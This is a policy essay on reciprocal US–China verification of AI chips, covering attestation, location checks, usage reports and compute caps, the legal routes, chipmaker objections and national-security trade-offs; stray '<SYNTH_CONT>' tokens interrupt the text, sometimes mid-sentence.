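Washington could try to impose the features without those laws, because the November rule keeps the worldwide scope of its controls on foreign-made AI chips, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Huizenga's text also covers transfers within a foreign country. In principle, American officials could require a location check on a Korean accelerator transferred within Seoul, but not on an Nvidia chip in Virginia. Korean officials would notice the difference, and Huizenga's text already directs the Commerce Department to be flexible where a country's data laws make the checks difficult.

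The Match Act takes a similar approach to chipmaking equipment. American officials would first negotiate with allies, then apply American controls to foreign companies as well. Eastland reports that ASML and Japan's Tokyo Electron would need American permission to service restricted machines in China, whereas an earlier version would have banned such work outright. The Dutch and Japanese governments run their own export licensing, so their consent would matter most if a deal with China included easier access to equipment. Even if the United States lifted its own controls, the Dutch government could still refuse a licence.

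Taiwan's consent matters because of its factories. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) describes how the November rule already makes chip fabricators treat many advanced designs as controlled AI chips unless the designer has an approved or authorised status. TSMC can comply by checking its customers. Beijing would not sign a treaty with Taiwan as an equal party, so Taipei would probably have to agree to foreign inspectors through a separate arrangement with Washington, as it did for nuclear inspections. Taipei and Washington already make agreements through unofficial offices.

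### Legal routes to a domestic mandate

A statute is the most direct way to require features on American chips. Congress has broad power over interstate commerce and could require attestation from every large accelerator sold or used in the country. Most bills need 60 votes to end debate in the Senate. Democrats will hold 56 seats from January, according to Lau and colleagues, so they would need at least four Republican votes. Trump would then have to sign the bill, or two-thirds of each chamber would have to override his veto.

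The statute would also have to cover searches and trade secrets. In *Marshall v. Barlow's* (1978), the Supreme Court held that federal safety inspectors generally needed a warrant to enter a business without its consent. Congress could create a quick warrant procedure for data centres, but it would have to specify whether Chinese inspectors could enter too. Officials who disclose a company's trade secrets without legal authority commit a crime, so the statute should state what they may share with Beijing.

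The president could restore some reporting without a new statute by using the Defense Production Act, as Biden did, if Congress keeps renewing the relevant powers. This would be quick, but it would mainly give the government information. The act is a poor legal basis for capping a training run, and it restricts the release of confidential business information.

A treaty needs the support of two-thirds of the senators present, or 67 if all of them vote. With 56 Democrats in favour, it would still need 11 Republicans. Even then, it might not bind Google or Nvidia directly. In *Medellín v. Texas* (2008), the Supreme Court held that courts cannot enforce a treaty as domestic law unless its own terms make it enforceable or Congress passes a law to implement it. A treaty on chip features would almost certainly need such a law, so its supporters would have to get that through Congress as well as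 win the Senate vote on the treaty. Presidents have also withdrawn from treaties without asking the Senate, and the courts have not stopped them.

**An executive agreement** does not need Senate approval if the president already has the power to carry it out. Trump could sign one with Xi and order federal agencies to comply, but he could not require a private company to install attestation unless an existing statute let him. His successor could drop the agreement. An arms control law also bars the president from limiting American armaments in a "militarily significant manner" without a treaty or further legislation. Nobody has tested whether AI chips count as armaments, but a cap that covered military data centres would raise the question. Congress could instead approve an agreement by simple majorities in both chambers, though Senate opponents could again insist on 60 votes.

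An agreement signed by the president alone might suit the first step of a phased deal. He could order a trial of attestation at a government-owned data centre, such as one at an Energy Department laboratory, and Xi could do the same at a Chinese state laboratory. The department would have to choose the site carefully, because it uses some of its most powerful computers for nuclear weapons work.

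## Objections from chipmakers, cloud companies and their customers

Since 2025 the American chip industry has been resisting a demand that exported chips have some check on their location, which is much milder than matching obligations. Companies wrote their objections with that demand in mind. Some of these objections matter less in a deal that also covers Huawei, but others become more serious when the inspectors work for the Chinese government.

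Nvidia has said the most in its own name, while AMD and the large cloud companies have mostly left the argument to trade groups. The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia and AMD both belong, said in March 2026 that it could not support mandates for "new, untested, and potentially infeasible on-chip mechanisms" (*SIA Statement on Chip Security Act*, 2026). According to the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, the Information Technology Industry Council, whose members include Amazon, Google and Microsoft, warned that tracking rules could make American chip companies less competitive. A trade group's statements have to be acceptable to all its members, so they are weak evidence of what any one company would accept.

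### New weaknesses for attackers

Nvidia set out its main objection in August 2025, days after Chinese regulators summoned it over the H20. In *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*, the company called built-in backdoors and kill switches "a gift to hackers and hostile actors". Nvidia's GPUs are in hospital scanners and air-traffic systems as well as data centres, and anyone who stole the ability to disable them could do great damage. The company compared building in a kill switch to a car dealer keeping a remote control for the customer's parking brake.

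This is a strong argument against remote shutdown, but a weaker one against attestation, in which a chip only reports information about itself. Nvidia sells attestation to its customers, and the post made an exception for optional software that the user controls. That exception would not cover a feature required by treaty, but Nvidia has since made Fleet Intelligence compulsory for neoclouds outside the United States.

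Luke O'Grady of the Center for Cybersecurity Policy and Law, a Washington non-profit, argues that a flaw in the location function could endanger the American military and its allies as well as export customers, because they all use the same chips. An attacker who found such a flaw could learn where sensitive chips are, or use the function to break into the systems around them. Supporters of the Chip Security Act reply that timed signals would use channels that chips already have for attestation, and would run separately from the customer's work.

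That reply is more convincing for the hardware than for the software, because any program that runs on thousands of servers and exchanges messages with the outside can contain a serious bug. Fleet Intelligence limits the danger by using published code that only reads data from the chips. If engineers built the treaty feature the same way, with no command to stop or slow a chip, an attacker who broke the feature itself could forge or block its replies but not halt anyone's work.

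### The Clipper chip

Nvidia and O'Grady both cite the Clipper chip as a warning. The National Security Agency designed it to encrypt telephone calls, and the Clinton administration announced it in April 1993. The government planned to split a copy of each chip's unique secret key between two agencies, so that police with legal authority could combine the halves and listen to a call.

At the start of a call, the chip sent a block of data called the Law Enforcement Access Field. The block held an encrypted copy of the key for that call, the chip's serial number and a 16-bit checksum, which the other chip used to confirm that the block was valid. In 1994 Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T, showed in *Protocol Failure in the Escrowed Encryption Standard* that the checksum was too short. It had only 65,536 possible values, so a user could try random blocks until one passed, which took about 42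 minutes on average, and then use the chip's strong encryption without the police being able to read the call. The attack let users block the government's access, so O'Grady is wrong to describe the flaw as allowing unauthorised access through the backdoor.

Storing everyone's keys in one place is dangerous when those keys can decrypt data. A thief with both halves of the key database could have listened to private calls. Central power to shut down chips is similarly dangerous, since one theft could affect all of them. Attestation does not require anyone to keep copies of the chips' private keys. The maker's certificate-signing key is still a valuable target, but a thief could use it only to pass off fake chips as genuine, not to read customers' data.

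Blaze's attack is more relevant to attestation, because the cheater owned the device and could experiment on it for as long as he liked. A host government would be in the same position with its own accelerators. Clipper's encryption algorithm also stayed secret until 1998, so most outside experts could not examine it. A sensible precaution would be to publish the treaty feature's design and pay people to attack it before anyone relies on it.

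Clipper was also voluntary for private buyers, and nearly all of them chose telephones without it. O'Grady notes that only one commercial phone ever used the chip. Buyers of large accelerators would not have that choice if American, allied and Chinese chips all carried the same feature, whereas a rule for American chips alone would still let them buy from Huawei.

### Is it feasible, and what would it cost?

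Nvidia has given different people different answers about feasibility. Former staffers told the news site Semafor that Nvidia had told congressional staff in 2025 that locating chips would take entirely new technology, and that the result would be easy to fool (Freedom Bunker, *He Wants This To Go Fast*, 2026). Representative Bill Foster told MIT Technology Review that when he discussed the technical details with Nvidia's representatives, their reaction was "yeah, of course we can do this". Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) adds that the representatives put nothing in writing and that Nvidia did not respond to requests for comment.

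Foster co-sponsors the Chip Security Act, so he has a reason to repeat a remark that helps the bill. But independent experts told Reuters in 2025 that much of the technology was already in Nvidia's chips, and the Center for AI Safety Action Fund quotes Nvidia as calling software location checks "technically feasible to develop". Google may already do something similar. Two sources told Reuters that it tracks the location of its TPUs across its data centres to guard against theft, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia GPU tracking tech proposed by US lawmakers in smuggling crackdown*.

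Nvidia's answers conflict less if they concern different tasks. Locating a chip is fairly easy if its owner cooperates. According to the Foundation for American Innovation, the H100 demonstration took a small team of generalist software engineers a few weeks. The foundation supports the bill but concedes that software checks are easier to fool than checks designed into tamper-proof hardware. Designing a check that withstands a determined owner is much harder. In October 2025, researchers used equipment costing less than $1,000 to spy on the memory of Intel and AMD servers, in work they called TEE.fail. They extracted secret keys, in some cases including attestation keys, and showed how to use them to undermine the protection on Nvidia GPUs. For matching obligations, "easy to spoof" is a more serious objection than "infeasible", because the owner may be a government.

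IAPS estimates that the software for timed location checks would cost less than $1 million to set up and maintain for several years. That presumably excludes a worldwide network of dedicated landmark servers, but 500 of them would cost $12.5 million a year by the earlier calculation, the price of only about 400 H100s in 2025. According to Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear* (2026), the Center for Security and Emerging Technology also found timed signals cheaper in September 2026 than the bill's other options, which include site inspections.

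Governments would still need some of the expensive options. IAPS's *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* points out that timed signals reveal little while chips are in transit or in a warehouse, and that an operator could use AI to fake a video inspection. It suggests using the signals as a first check and sending inspectors when something looks wrong.

Hardware changes cost more. O'Grady argues that extra components would use power and slow the chips down, and that even a small slowdown matters at scale. At about $31,000 per H100, a cluster of 20,000 costs roughly $625 million, so a 1 per cent loss of performance would waste about $6 million worth of chips and a 5 per cent loss about $31 million. This argument is weak against a software check that runs for a fraction of a second, but much stronger against the guarantee processor in the flexHEG design, which handles all data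 entering and leaving the chip.

The delay also depends on the type of change. According to one IAPS estimate cited by Transformer, location checks could take as little as six months to introduce, whereas major changes to a chip's architecture typically take two to three years. A matching deal would add time for foreign review. Nvidia aims to release a new generation of chips every year, so if Chinese inspectors took six months to approve each root of trust, customers would lose half of each chip's one-year lead over the next generation. Using one approved root of trust for several generations would avoid most of this delay but give attackers longer to find a flaw.

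### Lost trust abroad

Chipmakers also fear that foreign customers will avoid monitored chips. The Semiconductor Industry Association warns of damage to global trust, and O'Grady expects some countries to turn to other suppliers, including Chinese ones. The bill's lead sponsors predicted the opposite in a letter published by Senator Tom Cotton's office (2026), arguing that better checks would "open new markets" because American companies could sell with greater peace of mind. Six companies made a similar argument in a June 2026 letter to congressional leaders, predicting faster export approvals and larger deals, according to NBC News' *Bill that would mandate AI chip location tracking gains industry support*. Companies therefore disagree about the effect on sales, and both sides are relying on forecasts.

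Edward Snowden's disclosures about American surveillance offer a rough comparison. In 2013 Daniel Castro of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a Washington think tank, estimated that the leaks could cost American cloud companies $22 billion to $35 billion over three years. Amazon, Microsoft and Google kept growing quickly abroad, though they might have grown faster without the disclosures. Customers complained, and some governments wrote stricter data laws, but most buyers had no equally good alternative.

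Buyers of AI chips have even fewer alternatives now, because Huawei produces far less computing power than Nvidia. Some already accept closer checks because they need the chips. Richard Rudometkin is the executive at the reseller in Malaysia that was ready to adopt Fleet Intelligence. He still complained to Martin that the November export rules added another layer of compliance for honest customers who had already been vetted, and risked "vilifying an entire region".

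Matching obligations would help with the complaint about unfair treatment, since a data centre in Virginia would face the same checks as one in Johor. But they could also create a new problem of trust, because a Japanese bank that does not mind the American government knowing where its GPUs are may strongly object to the Chinese government knowing. Negotiators could let China check only chips inside the United States and leave allied data centres to their own governments or a neutral body. If allied governments did the checking, though, China would have to trust the reports of America's allies.

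### Customers' work and trade secrets

A location check can reveal very little about what a customer is doing, but other data can reveal much more. TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026) notes that Fleet Intelligence sends the GPUs' operating data to a cloud service run by Nvidia. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund cites such collection in defending the bill, arguing that companies already gather far more sensitive information, including power patterns that could reveal training schedules. That is a good reply to customers who already share those patterns with Nvidia, but it would not reassure customers who had to share them with Beijing. A treaty should therefore keep temperature and power data out of the attestation channel.

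The industry may guard the identity of its customers more closely than any other information. Semafor's report, as relayed by Freedom Bunker, describes January 2026 talks on the terms for selling H200s to China. Officials wanted sellers to identify their cloud customers before shipping any chips, and to screen every buyer of more than a few thousand chips. Nvidia's general counsel called the cloud-customer requirement a deal-killer, and the company pushed to raise the screening threshold to tens of thousands of chips. The account is second-hand, but it suggests that Nvidia worried more about restrictions on its customers than about signed replies from its chips.

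Usage reports would reveal even more about a company's business. A drug company might not want rivals to learn that it has suddenly rented 5,000 GPUs, and an AI laboratory might want to hide when its next model will finish training. The Chinese government also has close ties to companies that compete with American ones. A report on an American laboratory's computing could be useful to Alibaba's model developers, and details of how efficiently a cluster runs could help Huawei improve its own clusters.

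Governments can reduce this exposure by asking for less information. A cloud company could replace customers' names with codes and give totals in broad bands, such as 10²⁵ to 10²⁶ FLOP. It could also report three months late, so that rivals learned about a run only after it had ended. But inspectors may then learn about a forbidden training run too late to stop it, so late reports would suit a deal meant to build confidence much better than one meant to enforce a cap.

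### False alarms

Chips often fail, and a broken chip can look like a smuggled one because neither responds to a challenge. Meta's *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports 419 unexpected interruptions during 54 days of training on up to 16,384 H100s. It attributes about 78 per cent of them to confirmed or suspected hardware faults, which is roughly six a day. At the same rate, a data centre with 100,000 chips would have about 37 a day. Many such faults would not stop a chip from responding, but an inspector who treated every failure to respond as a violation would soon flag many compliant chips.

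Operators could have several days to restore a chip that has stopped responding, or to show it to an inspector if it is broken. Inspectors could also look for patterns, since 500 neighbouring chips that disappear overnight are more suspicious than 500 scattered failures over a month.

Location data can also mislead, because it does not show who is using a chip. O'Grady notes that a chip in Singapore could belong to Google's or Microsoft's cloud, or to a Chinese shell company training a model, and its coordinates would be the same. This is a serious problem for export controls, which depend on who uses the chip. It matters less for a matching deal on identity and location, which would only require checking whether a declared chip was still in its declared building.

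The cost of a false alarm depends on how inspectors respond to it. If they wrongly stopped a cluster of 20,000 chips for a day, and each chip rented for an illustrative $3 an hour, the operator would lose $1.44 million in rent. A laboratory that was using the cluster to train a model for a planned product launch could lose much more. Chipmakers and cloud companies would therefore want a rule requiring inspectors to visit before anyone orders a shutdown, and compensation for false alarms.

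Companies would also want legal protection for reporting in good faith. American banks have this protection when they report suspicious transactions to the government, so customers generally cannot sue them over mistaken reports. Banks now file millions of these reports a year, partly because failing to report is riskier for them than reporting too much. A company that faced penalties for missing a smuggled chip might likewise overwhelm inspectors with trivial reports.

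### How matching changes the interests involved

Nvidia and AMD would benefit from matching obligations mainly because Huawei would face the same rule. That benefit depends on the rule covering the Ascend chips that China exports as well as those it keeps at home. Otherwise Huawei could offer unmonitored chips to a customer in Malaysia who disliked being checked. Both companies would also want the rule to cover Google's TPUs and Amazon's Trainium chips, so that American customers could not avoid it by switching to them.

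Matching obligations would impose new duties on Nvidia at home, where most of its chips are, without reopening the Chinese market. Its sales to Chinese data centres were near zero by August 2026, according to The Standard. A cap on the national stock of chips would be worse for Nvidia, because it would stop customers from buying more, while attestation adds a little to the cost of each chip. Nvidia could therefore support matching attestation and still lobby hard against a cap.

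Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* describes how Nvidia led a successful campaign in 2025 against the GAIN AI Act, which would have let American buyers purchase AI chips before China could. Senator Jim Banks, the bill's sponsor, says Nvidia spent $5 million on the campaign. The cloud companies wanted more chips for themselves and did not share Nvidia's interest in gaining more customers. The Wall Street Journal reported in November 2025 that Microsoft publicly supported the bill and that Amazon had privately told Senate staff it did too.

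By 30 November 2026 Nvidia's tone had changed. It endorsed "first and best access" for American and allied customers and said it trusted Congress to decide which chips, and how many, could go to countries of concern. CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers* reported that the company had also promised to visit customers' sites after delivery and created the post of chief compliance officer. Huang was due to testify that week about how Nvidia's chips had reached China, so the company had strong reasons to be agreeable. None of its promises covers chips in American data centres.

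Hyperscalers would do most of the practical work under a matching deal. They own the buildings that Chinese inspectors would enter, and they have promised their customers confidentiality. Trade groups also object that many data centres are air-gapped, meaning cut off from outside networks. The bill's supporters reply that these sites could use audits instead. Under a matching deal, though, the auditors might be Chinese, so a cloud company might prefer a one-way connection that let signed replies out. The rules might also help hyperscalers against smaller competitors, such as a neocloud with one site, that could not spread the cost of lawyers and inspections over as many customers.

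AI laboratories would benefit most from secure chips, but caps would also hurt them most. In *Reimagining Secure Infrastructure for Advanced AI* (2024), OpenAI called for accelerators that can prove their identity and keep model weights encrypted until they reach the chip, to prevent theft. An outside government could use much of the same technology to check chips, though OpenAI did not propose that. Its leaders had gone further in 2023, writing in *Governance of Superintelligence* that the most powerful AI projects would probably need international inspection eventually, and that tracking computing and energy use "could go a long way" towards making it practical. This supports usage reporting in principle, but the statement predates OpenAI's current revenue and competition, and it did not include an offer to let Chinese officials inspect a data centre.

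Anthropic has put more emphasis on staying ahead of China. In April 2025 it urged the Commerce Department to keep the AI diffusion rule, tighten parts of it and spend more on stopping smugglers. A company with that view could support location checks on exported chips and still oppose a matching cap that let Chinese developers catch up. Laboratories can also favour slower AI development without supporting checks on chips, since governments could test and license models instead. Their positions on a cap would probably depend on when it took effect. A laboratory halfway through a training run larger than the limit would lose a great deal, while one that had just finished such a run would keep its model and gain protection from rivals.

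## National-security objections

Security officials can object that America is ahead and so has no reason to show China anything. This is a more basic objection than those of chipmakers, who object mainly to costs and lost customers, and putting the same feature on Huawei's chips does little to answer it. "When you're leading, you don't open it up to each other," Trump told reporters after the September summit, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. He said the lead was at least a year and perhaps two, but didn't explain how he measured it.

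Critics can also object that reports might reveal military and intelligence computing, that Beijing might attack any feature it can check, that China could cheat more easily than an open society, and that caps might hold American companies back while secret Chinese capacity grew. Some of these objections are strong against caps but weak against attestation.

### The argument from the American lead

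Brett Guthrie, the Republican chair of the House Energy and Commerce Committee, said in September that it was "extremely naive and extremely dangerous" to limit American AI and expect China to follow. At the same event, Democratic Representative Greg Casar called for an "enforceable and verifiable treaty with China", as MeriTalk's *Rep. Casar* reported. A week later, Maria Cantwell and 16 other senators asked Trump to discuss "technological verification" of any terms he reached with Xi, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell & Colleagues Push Trump To Negotiate AI Guardrails With Xi Jinping*. In these statements, neither Casar nor the senators proposed letting China check American chips.

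Guthrie has a good argument against an American pause that China might ignore, but under a matching deal, American duties would begin only when Chinese ones did. Vice President JD Vance came closer to the difficulty in 2025. When an interviewer asked whether the United States might pause AI development if it became too dangerous, he said he didn't know, because if America paused, "does the People's Republic of China not take a pause?" *Avoiding an AI Arms Race with Assurance Technologies* (Ammann and Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) treats this as a problem of checking compliance, which features in the chips could help solve.

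Trump's argument is harder to answer. Earlier in September he had said that "whoever wins AI, wins", quoted in Common Dreams' *Sanders Urges 'Great Deal Maker' Trump to Forge 'Comprehensive' AI Treaty*. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) argues that two rivals will want to warn each other about large training runs only if neither expects a temporary lead to become permanent. A government that expects to win outright would weaken its own advantage by giving warning. An official who took Trump's statement literally would therefore have little reason to accept usage reports and even less to accept a cap. Chang Jun Yan, who teaches military studies in Singapore, told the BBC that a deal on AI would be "next to impossible" because both governments see AI as a core security interest.

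However, whether the leading side gives up more depends on the feature. A cap would reduce the American lead, while attestation would not limit how many chips American companies buy or how they use them. Washington might even learn more than it revealed, because American companies already publish a good deal about their data centres, while the owners of many chips in China remain unknown.

Casar thinks a pause would slow China too, because Chinese developers train their models on American ones. That may be partly true, but he gave no estimate of the effect.

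### Why monitoring can expose too much

Rivals would save a lot of money if they agreed to limit their weapons and checked each other, yet they rarely do. The usual explanation is that each fears the other will cheat. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) points out that a state could remove this fear by letting inspectors go wherever they liked. It argues that states refuse because the inspectors would also learn things useful to an enemy in a war, such as where the state's defences are weak.

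In their model, one state might arm in secret and the other monitors it. More openness raises the chance of detecting cheating but also exposes more secrets. Let L be the lowest chance of detection that would deter the first state from cheating. Let H be the chance of detection at the greatest openness it can safely allow. Beyond that point, the monitoring state would rather exploit what it had learned than keep the deal. An agreement that depends on inspections can last only if:

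L ≤ H

Suppose, to use invented figures, that Washington needs a 60 per cent chance each year of detecting a secret Chinese cluster, and Beijing believes that any inspection access giving more than a 40 per cent chance would expose its military networks. No inspection scheme would then satisfy both governments.

The model also implies that if monitoring revealed only whether a state was complying, the two sides could always reach a deal, however tempting it was to cheat, because they could make the monitoring as thorough as they needed. Engineering checks to reveal less may therefore do more for an agreement than diplomatic efforts to build trust.

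Iraq is Coe and Vaynman's most striking case. It had suspended its programmes for weapons of mass destruction by 1996, yet it obstructed the most intrusive inspections because it believed the United States would use them to help overthrow Saddam Hussein. Iraq had grounds for suspicion, since American intelligence used the UN inspections as cover for eavesdropping, as newspapers reported in 1999. Without full inspections, the United States could not be sure that the programmes had ended, and this contributed to the 2003 invasion. The United States faces no comparable threat of invasion, but Chinese officials deciding whether to admit American inspectors would probably remember Iraq's experience.

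A matching deal has to pass this test for each side. Coe and Vaynman find similar results when both sides can arm and monitor each other. Reciprocity doesn't remove the problem, because giving the US access to a Chinese data centre doesn't protect the secrets in an American one.

### What each feature would expose

The severity of the trade-off depends largely on what other secret work is done at the same site. American military and intelligence agencies rent a lot of computing from the companies that a deal would cover. In 2022 the Pentagon chose Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle for cloud contracts worth up to $9 billion. The agencies' most secret work runs in separate data centres cut off from the public internet, so a check on an ordinary commercial site would not reach it. Less sensitive defence work is harder to separate. Daley warns that a single cluster might serve commercial products,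 intelligence analysis and military programmes.

Attestation would show how many chips a building held. For the largest commercial sites, Beijing can already estimate this from satellite images and company announcements. Constant checking could also reveal how reliable American computing is through patterns of failed replies, but inspectors could limit this by challenging a small random sample. The Heritage Foundation notes that a timing check can confirm a chip's location without sending any other data. If a deal set no limit on chips, a government that hid 10,000 of them would make the other's count wrong but gain no extra computing power. Both governments could therefore tolerate a fairly low chance of detection, which makes L easier to reach.

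Usage reports are more dangerous, mainly because they describe the class of work. A cloud site with 100,000 chips might normally use 8,000 for government work, but 30,000 during a crisis over Taiwan. The site's total FLOP might hardly change, because the government would have displaced other customers, but Beijing could see from a breakdown by class of work that American agencies were suddenly busy. Leaving out the breakdown would hide this but make the reports much less useful for finding training runs.

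The US government is unlikely to send Beijing monthly figures on its intelligence computing, since it already keeps less revealing information secret. According to the Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*, a June 2026 executive order set up a classified benchmark for the cyber abilities of advanced models, reflecting a concern that public thresholds could reveal details of cyber operations.

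Caps have the worst trade-off because inspectors would need both usage reports and some assurance that nobody had hidden chips elsewhere. Cheating would also be more tempting, because a secret run above the cap gives a bigger advantage when the rival is obeying it. Coe and Vaynman argue that a limit of 100 nuclear weapons needs less monitoring than a total ban, since a few hidden weapons would change the balance less. Similarly, a high cap needs less intrusive checks than a low one, though it also prevents less.

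Researchers who work on verification are more optimistic. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Verification for International AI Governance* concludes that governments could verify rules for AI in data centres within a few years with serious effort. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, describe six largely independent ways to check compliance, using chips, external devices and people. But they expect that a determined state could get around the technical ones until research has progressed much further, so the optimism currently rests on designs.

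### Attacking the check itself

Chinese intelligence would look for ways to exploit the connection that lets an inspector query a chip. The risk would be greater if many chips shared a flawed design. However, Scher and colleagues think today's AI chips probably could not withstand an attack by a determined state even without this connection. As with Nvidia's objection to kill switches, the added danger is much greater if the feature can stop a chip than if it only signs replies.

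Baker and colleagues urge caution about checks that can also be used for enforcement, and suggest that several parties should have to approve any enforcement. Ammann and Hastings-Woodhouse propose a similar vote before anyone changes the rules inside the chips. With only two governments voting, Beijing could block a change that American chips urgently need if both must approve it, or impose a change on those chips if either can act alone. Neutral members could break a tie, but the Pentagon would then depend on their votes to keep its suppliers' chips running.

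Engineers could instead put the check outside the chip. In *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026) propose tapping every data cable between a cluster and the outside world and recording hashes of what passes through. Their design uses passive splitters, which copy the light in an optical fibre and contain no processor for an attacker to take over. They expect a demonstration device to cost about as much as employing a small team of engineers for a few months.

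An inspector could later demand the original data behind any hash, and the operator would have to send it to a secure facility for checking. This approach makes the chip harder to attack, but it could require a company to hand over far more sensitive material than a signed reply would reveal. It suits usage reports, which need some evidence about the work, better than it suits a simple count of chips.

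### Who could cheat more easily

The objection is right about commercial sites. Amazon would find it hard to hide 100,000 chips because it would have to mislead its auditors, its suppliers and hundreds of employees who could call a journalist or a lawyer. By contrast, a Huawei engineer who told a foreign inspector about a secret government cluster would risk prosecution for espionage, and no newspaper in China would print the story.

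It is weaker for government sites, because a free press often takes years to uncover secret programmes, while a forbidden training run might take three months. The National Security Agency began monitoring some Americans' international calls without warrants in 2001. *The New York Times* revealed this in December 2005, after holding the story for about a year at the government's request.

Scher and colleagues propose interviewing researchers, data-centre staff and the technicians who install the cooling, and setting up programmes for whistleblowers. They expect people to come forward because governments would sign an agreement like theirs only if many people feared AI. Governments might sign a mild deal on attestation without much public alarm, so the same expectation doesn't apply to it. Baker and colleagues say it is unclear how well whistleblower programmes work, since that depends on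 how many people know the secret and how loyal they are. American intelligence might catch what whistleblowers missed, but Washington could not always show Beijing the evidence without revealing its sources or methods.

China's secrecy also makes inspections more threatening to China. Coe and Vaynman compare a country with a free press, where civilian companies own the sites, with one where the government controls the press and the military runs the sites. Inspections threaten the second country more because less about it is already public. Chinese leaders might therefore be more likely to refuse intrusive checks at the outset than to accept them and cheat.

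### Secret Chinese capacity under a cap

A cap on training compute would make a small hidden stock of chips important, because it would stop American companies from using their much larger stock to train a bigger model. If the United States and China both accepted a cap of 10²⁶ FLOP on any training run and China hid 50,000 H100-equivalents, those chips could reach the cap in about 58 days at 40 per cent utilisation and then exceed it. Without a cap, they would hardly worry Washington, since they amount to about 0.3 per cent of the 17.1 million H100-equivalents that Stanford HAI counted worldwide.

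Koopmanschap and Barten describe how hard such a stock would be to find. A site with 10,000 H100-equivalents usually needs large cooling towers, which stand out beside a fairly small building. A site with 1,000 has cooling equipment like that of a hospital or hotel, and 100 fit in a 12-metre container. In one test, software searching satellite images found every data centre above 10 megawatts in the sample and missed all four smaller ones. China could therefore keep its 50,000 chips at ten linked sites of about 5 megawatts each.

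Koopmanschap and Barten think about a million chips worldwide might remain unaccounted for after further tracing, which roughly limits how large a secret cluster could be. They also argue that tracking chips from the factory would keep new ones out of secret sites. But they do not examine how the United States and China would check that each was tracking its own chips honestly, which is the central question for a matching deal. If officials at SMIC's plants recorded good chips as defective and sent them elsewhere, American inspectors who did not catch this at the factory would probably miss it altogether.

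Washington could respond faster to a forbidden Chinese run under a cap on run size than under a cap on the national stock of chips. American companies would still have their chips, so if inspectors found such a run, Washington could suspend the cap and companies could quickly start larger runs. Under a stock cap, they might first have to buy and install more chips, which could take many months. Both responses depend on someone detecting the Chinese run.

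### Exempting military sites

Governments could protect classified computing by exempting it, but China would get the same exemption and would decide which of its buildings are military. Under an attestation deal, the exemption would leave each government's count incomplete. Under a cap, it could defeat the purpose, since either government could do a forbidden run on an army base.

The two governments could limit the exemption by metering electricity outside the fence. An allowance of 10 megawatts per country would power roughly 10,000 H100s, which would need nearly ten months to reach 10²⁶ FLOP at 40 per cent utilisation. Newer chips would take less time, and a hidden generator could supply unmetered power. The Pentagon might also find 10 megawatts far too little, but any increase would also apply to China.

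Refusing exemptions also has a drawback. *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* suggests that checks may have to withstand a hostile state, especially if the rules cover military AI. Such checks need the most access.

Scher and Thiergart recommend keeping AI data centres away from sensitive military facilities, so that inspectors can visit the data centres without seeing the facilities. They think governments could arrange this within one or two years. American policy has been moving the other way. In October 2025 the Air Force invited companies to lease land on five of its bases for AI data centres. If companies build there, the US government will have to choose between admitting Chinese inspectors to an air base and exempting a large commercial data centre from inspection.

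### Giving inspectors less to see

Governments could report one national total instead of a figure for each site. This would hide much of the detail, but Beijing could subtract the computing it already knows about. If the American total were 1,000 units and companies had published figures adding up to 940, the remaining 60 would belong to the government and a few smaller firms. A sudden rise in that remainder to 90 could mean that the government was expanding its computing. To prevent this inference, Washington would have to leave government computing out of the total, which would bring back the military exemption.

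Delaying reports would protect current operations but prevent timely warnings, and the protection might not last because, as Daley points out, analysts can store old figures and study them again with better AI. Even totals could reveal when a laboratory runs its experiments if analysts combined them with power use, hiring and satellite images. *Better Monitoring and Better Spying (2021)* makes the general point that better monitoring technology can also improve espionage.

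Managed access, which earlier arms treaties have used, would let an operator cover some equipment while still showing that it complies. This could work well for attestation, because an inspector could pick a rack at random, check the serial numbers and enclosures, and watch the chips sign a challenge without seeing any customer's data. Usage reports are harder to check this way, because the inspector needs evidence of what the chips were doing, and any screen or log that the operator covers could hide forbidden work.

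Daley wants the inspected side to be able to verify what inspectors collected, kept and passed on. He cites research that reduced leaks in six narrow verification tasks, but that research has not shown that a whole inspection system could do the same against a hostile state.

### A neutral recipient

The two governments could send their data to a body that neither controls. Daley proposes a jointly run technical secretariat, which would compare reports with chip inventories and ask for access when something looked wrong. Beijing would then see the secretariat's findings instead of Amazon's records. But a secretariat holding both countries' records would be a major target for espionage. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI (2025)* lists American and allied fears of Chinese espionage among the reasons an international AI agency might exclude China. Excluding China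 would make the agency easier to protect, but a matching deal requires China's participation.

Ammann and Hastings-Woodhouse would have each chip check its own compliance with the rules, so that most of the data need not be collected. Some checks could use zero-knowledge proofs, which show that a statement is true without revealing anything else. A chip might prove that a run stayed below a cap while keeping the code and data secret. These proofs still take too much computing for most AI work, and they could not show that a country had declared all its chips.

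Someone would also have to decide how to respond to a suspicious result. The Asia Society finds that in both governments, the people who understand advanced models are often not the people with authority. A secretariat could warn Washington within hours and then wait weeks while the Commerce Department, the Treasury and the intelligence agencies argued over who should answer.

### Which feature survives best

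Attestation withstands national-security objections best, provided that it covers only commercial sites and cannot shut down a chip. A cheater would gain little from hiding chips, so the checks could be light enough to protect most secrets. Attestation might also be easier to defend in Washington, since the Heritage Foundation has already made a conservative security case for location checks on exported chips. But Heritage wants those checks to keep American chips away from China, and supporting them is very different from letting Chinese officials run checks in Virginia.

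Usage reports might withstand these objections if they were limited to delayed, approximate totals for commercial sites. Caps are the hardest to defend because they create the strongest temptation to cheat and require the most access, and the United States would lose part of its lead if it made a mistake. Washington would probably accept that risk only if it feared an unrestrained race more than a Chinese violation.

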